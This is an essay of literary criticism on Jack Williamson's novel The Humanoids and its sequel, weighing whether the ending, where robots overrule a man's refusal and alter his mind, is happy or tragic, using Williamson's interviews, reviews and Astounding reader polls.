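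Williamson told McCaffery that he planned for the humanoids to acquire the psychic powers and use them to brainwash everyone. The book would close on "a tragic conclusion" seen through the eyes of people who had only been made to think they were happy. Much of the last chapter fits this plan. Ruth, too, stopped being unhappy once the humanoids gave her euphoride. White's conversion removes the one man who might have organised another revolt, and the plans for Andromeda mean that even another galaxy will soon be no refuge.

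George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published the same year as *The Humanoids*, ends similarly, with Winston Smith loving Big Brother. Hardly anyone takes that for a happy ending, because Orwell describes the torture that produced the love and how it broke Winston. Williamson's ending is much harder to read as a tragedy, because his machines are gentle and their patient wakes up feeling well.

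Williamson could have used the narrator to help readers judge the ending. In the opening scene of the Astounding serial, the narrator knows more than the characters do. He compares Ironsmith to Einstein, then adds that the sergeant at the gate didn't know about Einstein's days as a clerk and wouldn't have cared. After that, readers may expect him to step in again if the hero's happiness is false. Williamson instead stayed inside Forester's point of view, which is the more interesting choice but leaves readers to infer the horror.

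### A man cured of hatred

Taken at face value, the last chapter describes a recovery. Forester begins the book ill and overworked and ends his rebellion in a rage. The humanoids take away the rage but leave him able to recognise an old comrade and understand what has happened to him, which is much more than they left Sledge or the drugged Ruth.

Jane's errand, to choose new worlds in another galaxy, is the best evidence on this side. The main complaint against the humanoids is that they give people nothing to do, and Williamson himself said that they threatened mankind with stagnation, but her work is hardly stagnant.

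Williamson had himself been treated and felt better for it. He told McCaffery that in the 1930s he was unhappy, very shy with girls, and trying to run his life by reason "in defiance of emotion". He spent a year in analysis with Dr. Charles Tidd in 1936–37, decided it hadn't gone far enough, and went back for another year in 1940–41. Afterwards he married a girl he had known at school, joined the Masons, the Methodist Church and the Rotary Club, and felt that he was "joining the human race". He thought the analysis had helped him accept himself more than it had changed him.

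Williamson didn't compare any of this with Forester's cure, but someone with that history could easily have imagined a hostile, overworked man coming out of treatment grateful, though he could also have imagined the opposite. During the analysis he wrote *Darker Than You Think*, a novel whose psychologist is "very definitely not a hero", and he suspected that it expressed some unkind feelings about Tidd, whom he liked and who had helped him a lot.

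The blurb in the March 1948 Astounding gave readers of the serial another reason to expect a happy ending, because it said that man needed the robots' rule even though he hated it. The blurb fits Forester's story, since he hates the humanoids for most of the book and stops hating them at the end.

### Two endings in one

Ryan F, the 2012 reviewer, enjoyed the book but calls its ending "a bit of a mess", with some deliberate ambiguity and some real confusion about its politics. The reviewer blames either the anything-goes habits of the period or a serial that went wrong for lack of planning. The reviewer also complains that Williamson introduces the band of psychics at length and then mostly drops them, and that he hints at a mystery in Ironsmith's origins that never develops, since Ironsmith turns out to be "just a robot-loving, wife-stealing jerk".

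Schlock Value is more patient with Ironsmith and says that much of the later story is about discovering why he is allowed to smoke and ride a bicycle when nobody else is. But readers never get a good reason why other sensible people can't live as he does. This matters because the ending is fairly happy if the humanoids' care eventually leads to a life like Ironsmith's, but not if only their favourites live that way.

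Williamson probably had a plan, but he seems to have added a conflicting idea as he wrote. He told McCaffery that he needed to know a book's ending while he worked on it, though he also trusted his intuition to let the story grow in ways he hadn't planned. He planned a story in which the machines use psychic powers to brainwash people. While writing it, he made those powers the reward of people who have given up hatred. For the first idea to work, the powers must be frightening in the humanoids' hands, but the second makes anyone who can use them look good, including the humanoids.

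Magazine readers didn't seem to mind the ending. In August, Astounding Science Fiction (1948) reported how they had ranked the five stories in the May issue, with one point for a first place, two for a second and so on. The serial's conclusion came top with an average of 1.85, ahead of A. E. van Vogt's "The Rull" at 2.25. Campbell admitted that a reasonably accurate sample would take about a thousand letters, more than he ordinarily got. In a letter in the same issue, William Dorion of New York ranked the second instalment second among the April stories and expected the conclusion to be "worth while waiting for". The vote suggests that other readers enjoyed the serial too, but they could have enjoyed its ending whether they found it happy or chilling.

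### What a changed man's approval is worth

Forester's contentment is the main evidence that the humanoids were right, but it is very weak evidence. He would say he was content after either a successful cure or successful brainwashing, so readers can't use his report to determine which happened.

People can still sometimes trust a person who has come through treatment. A man who has recovered from depression may say he is glad of the drugs that helped him, and his friends usually believe him, but they have more evidence than his word. He may have asked for help, he can stop taking the drugs, and he is probably returning to things he cared about before he fell ill. Williamson's psychoanalysis meets all these conditions. He chose it, left after a year, went back when he wanted more, and remained free to put an unpleasant psychologist in a novel.

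Forester refused help after Mansfield had explained everything, so the humanoids can't claim that he didn't understand. They could reply that his refusal was part of the illness, since he had just lost his wife to a rival and had been trying to wreck the new brain. His anger may have impaired his judgment, and that might justify stopping him or making him wait, but it doesn't show that a calmer Forester would have agreed with them.

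If the humanoids had removed only Forester's hatred, he would probably still have some objections. He could feel no anger and still think that Ruth should have had a say before they drugged her, or that he should have his telescope back. The happy reading looks weaker still because White, who had opposed the humanoids longer than Forester had, comes out of their hands equally enthusiastic. A calm complaint from either man would have supported that reading better than their enthusiasm does. Two stubborn opponents might both change their minds in thirty years, but since the machines worked on both men, it is more likely that they removed the disagreement along with the anger.

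### Ironsmith, Ruth and Mansfield

The happy reading therefore depends on someone with an unaltered mind approving of the humanoids. Ironsmith is the obvious candidate. In the serial's first chapter, in Astounding, the sergeant says that Ironsmith never seems to worry about anything, and that he wanted Ruth but didn't seem upset when the director married her. This was years before the humanoids took over, so they needn't have altered his brain to make him so easy-going. The sergeant also says that Ironsmith and Ruth could have made "a mighty happy pair", and he turns out to be right, since they end up together in the novel.

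But Ironsmith enjoys privileges that the humanoids deny to other people, and he is a natural optimist, so his good spirits are weak evidence about the humanoids.

Ruth's choice of Ironsmith is good evidence about her marriage, since her husband had neglected her for years, but it is less useful for judging the machines, because they had already drugged her once.

Mansfield should be the best witness, because he invented the humanoids, regretted it and then came to accept them. His reliability depends on how the novel relates to "With Folded Hands". If the two tell one continuous story, Mansfield is Sledge under another name, and the humanoids have already operated on his brain. His conversion would then be no better evidence than Forester's. He may instead be a different version of the character, since he remembers his past and can argue about it, which Sledge could not do after the operation.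 But Ruth got her memory back, so Mansfield might have too, and a reader can't safely rule out either possibility.

That leaves Ironsmith as the only strong supporter whose mind is probably his own, and he has the most to gain.

### Williamson's intention and Campbell's part in it

If Williamson meant the ending as a tragedy, that may settle the question. He described the plan clearly to McCaffery, and he told Tibbetts in 1983 that "With Folded Hands" had "said the same thing more effectively". Nobody doubts that the novelette ends badly, so if the novel says the same thing, it ends badly too.

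Both statements come from the 1980s, however, and Williamson sounded different in 1948. He reviewed J. B. Rhine's *The Reach of the Mind* for the August issue of Astounding Science Fiction, and ended by mentioning his own serial, which had finished three months before. He called mankind's "paraphysical attributes", meaning its psychic powers, "the final answer to the overgrown physical science of the humanoids". He added that Rhine's research might "likewise rescue" people from the aftermath of nuclear physics. The word "likewise" suggests that the powers had rescued people in the story, which is hard to reconcile with a tragedy.

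The review also casts some doubt on Williamson's memory. In the 1980s he said that Rhine had half persuaded him "for a few days". But in the review, months after he had written the serial, he still found the evidence for psychic powers "convincing", declared that the critics "have been silenced", and thought such a power under conscious control would be more powerful than nuclear fission. If he later played down his belief in the powers, he may also have remembered his ending as darker than he meant it.

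The review is imperfect evidence. Williamson was praising a book on Campbell's favourite subject in Campbell's magazine, and he may have made his serial sound more hopeful to suit the occasion. He also says he wrote the serial before he read this particular book, so some of his enthusiasm may have come later. And he was writing about the magazine version, while the fifty newspapers reviewed the 1949 novel.

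The review may also help to explain a confusion in the interview with McCaffery, who asked whether Campbell had inspired the idea of psychic powers defeating the humanoids, which doesn't happen. Williamson answered "Yes, Campbell came up with the idea of that conclusion", but then described his plan for a conclusion in which the machines get the powers and win. He can't have meant both, so he was probably agreeing that Campbell had suggested the powers and didn't correct the rest of the question.

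We can only infer how much further Campbell's suggestion went. Judging by the blurb and the review, it was probably the hopeful idea that people with idle hands will develop their minds and so find an answer to the machines. That would have suited Campbell. The twist that the humanoids take over the answer for themselves seems to be Williamson's, since he began the book partly convinced that nothing could destroy a perfect machine. If so, the ending is ambiguous because he followed his editor's suggestion while still believing in his own earlier story.

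Williamson's intention, even if clear, would not settle everything, because he thought he had failed to carry it out. He told McCaffery that the result was "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and that the novel, though his most successful in sales and translations, wasn't completely successful as art. He was easier on himself with Tibbetts, saying that "ambiguity is not really bad". His account is good evidence that the tragic reading has a basis in the book, but it can't show that the hopeful reading is wrong, because he admitted that the book allows it.

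The events of the story, though, support the tragic reading better. The humanoids overrule Forester's informed refusal, and afterwards no one they have treated disagrees with them about anything. Jane's journey and a peaceful galaxy are real goods that support the hopeful reading, but neither required the humanoids to change Forester's mind by force.

### The Humanoid Touch

Williamson returned to the problem in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), and told McCaffery that he had "tried to work out an alternative" there. People again flee the humanoids, and refugees have settled on the cold planet Kai. Its neighbour Malili is home to the Leleyo, who live without machines.

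This gives Williamson a choice he didn't have in 1949. Forester could fight the humanoids or give in to them, but either way he was an inventor of terrible weapons, the sort of man they were built to control. The Leleyo have no such weapons, so the usual argument for guarding people hardly applies to them. They also avoid the difficulty with Forester's cure, because no humanoid had to make them peaceful. This answer is less troubling than the earlier novel's, but it would be little use to Forester's planet, which already had the missiles.
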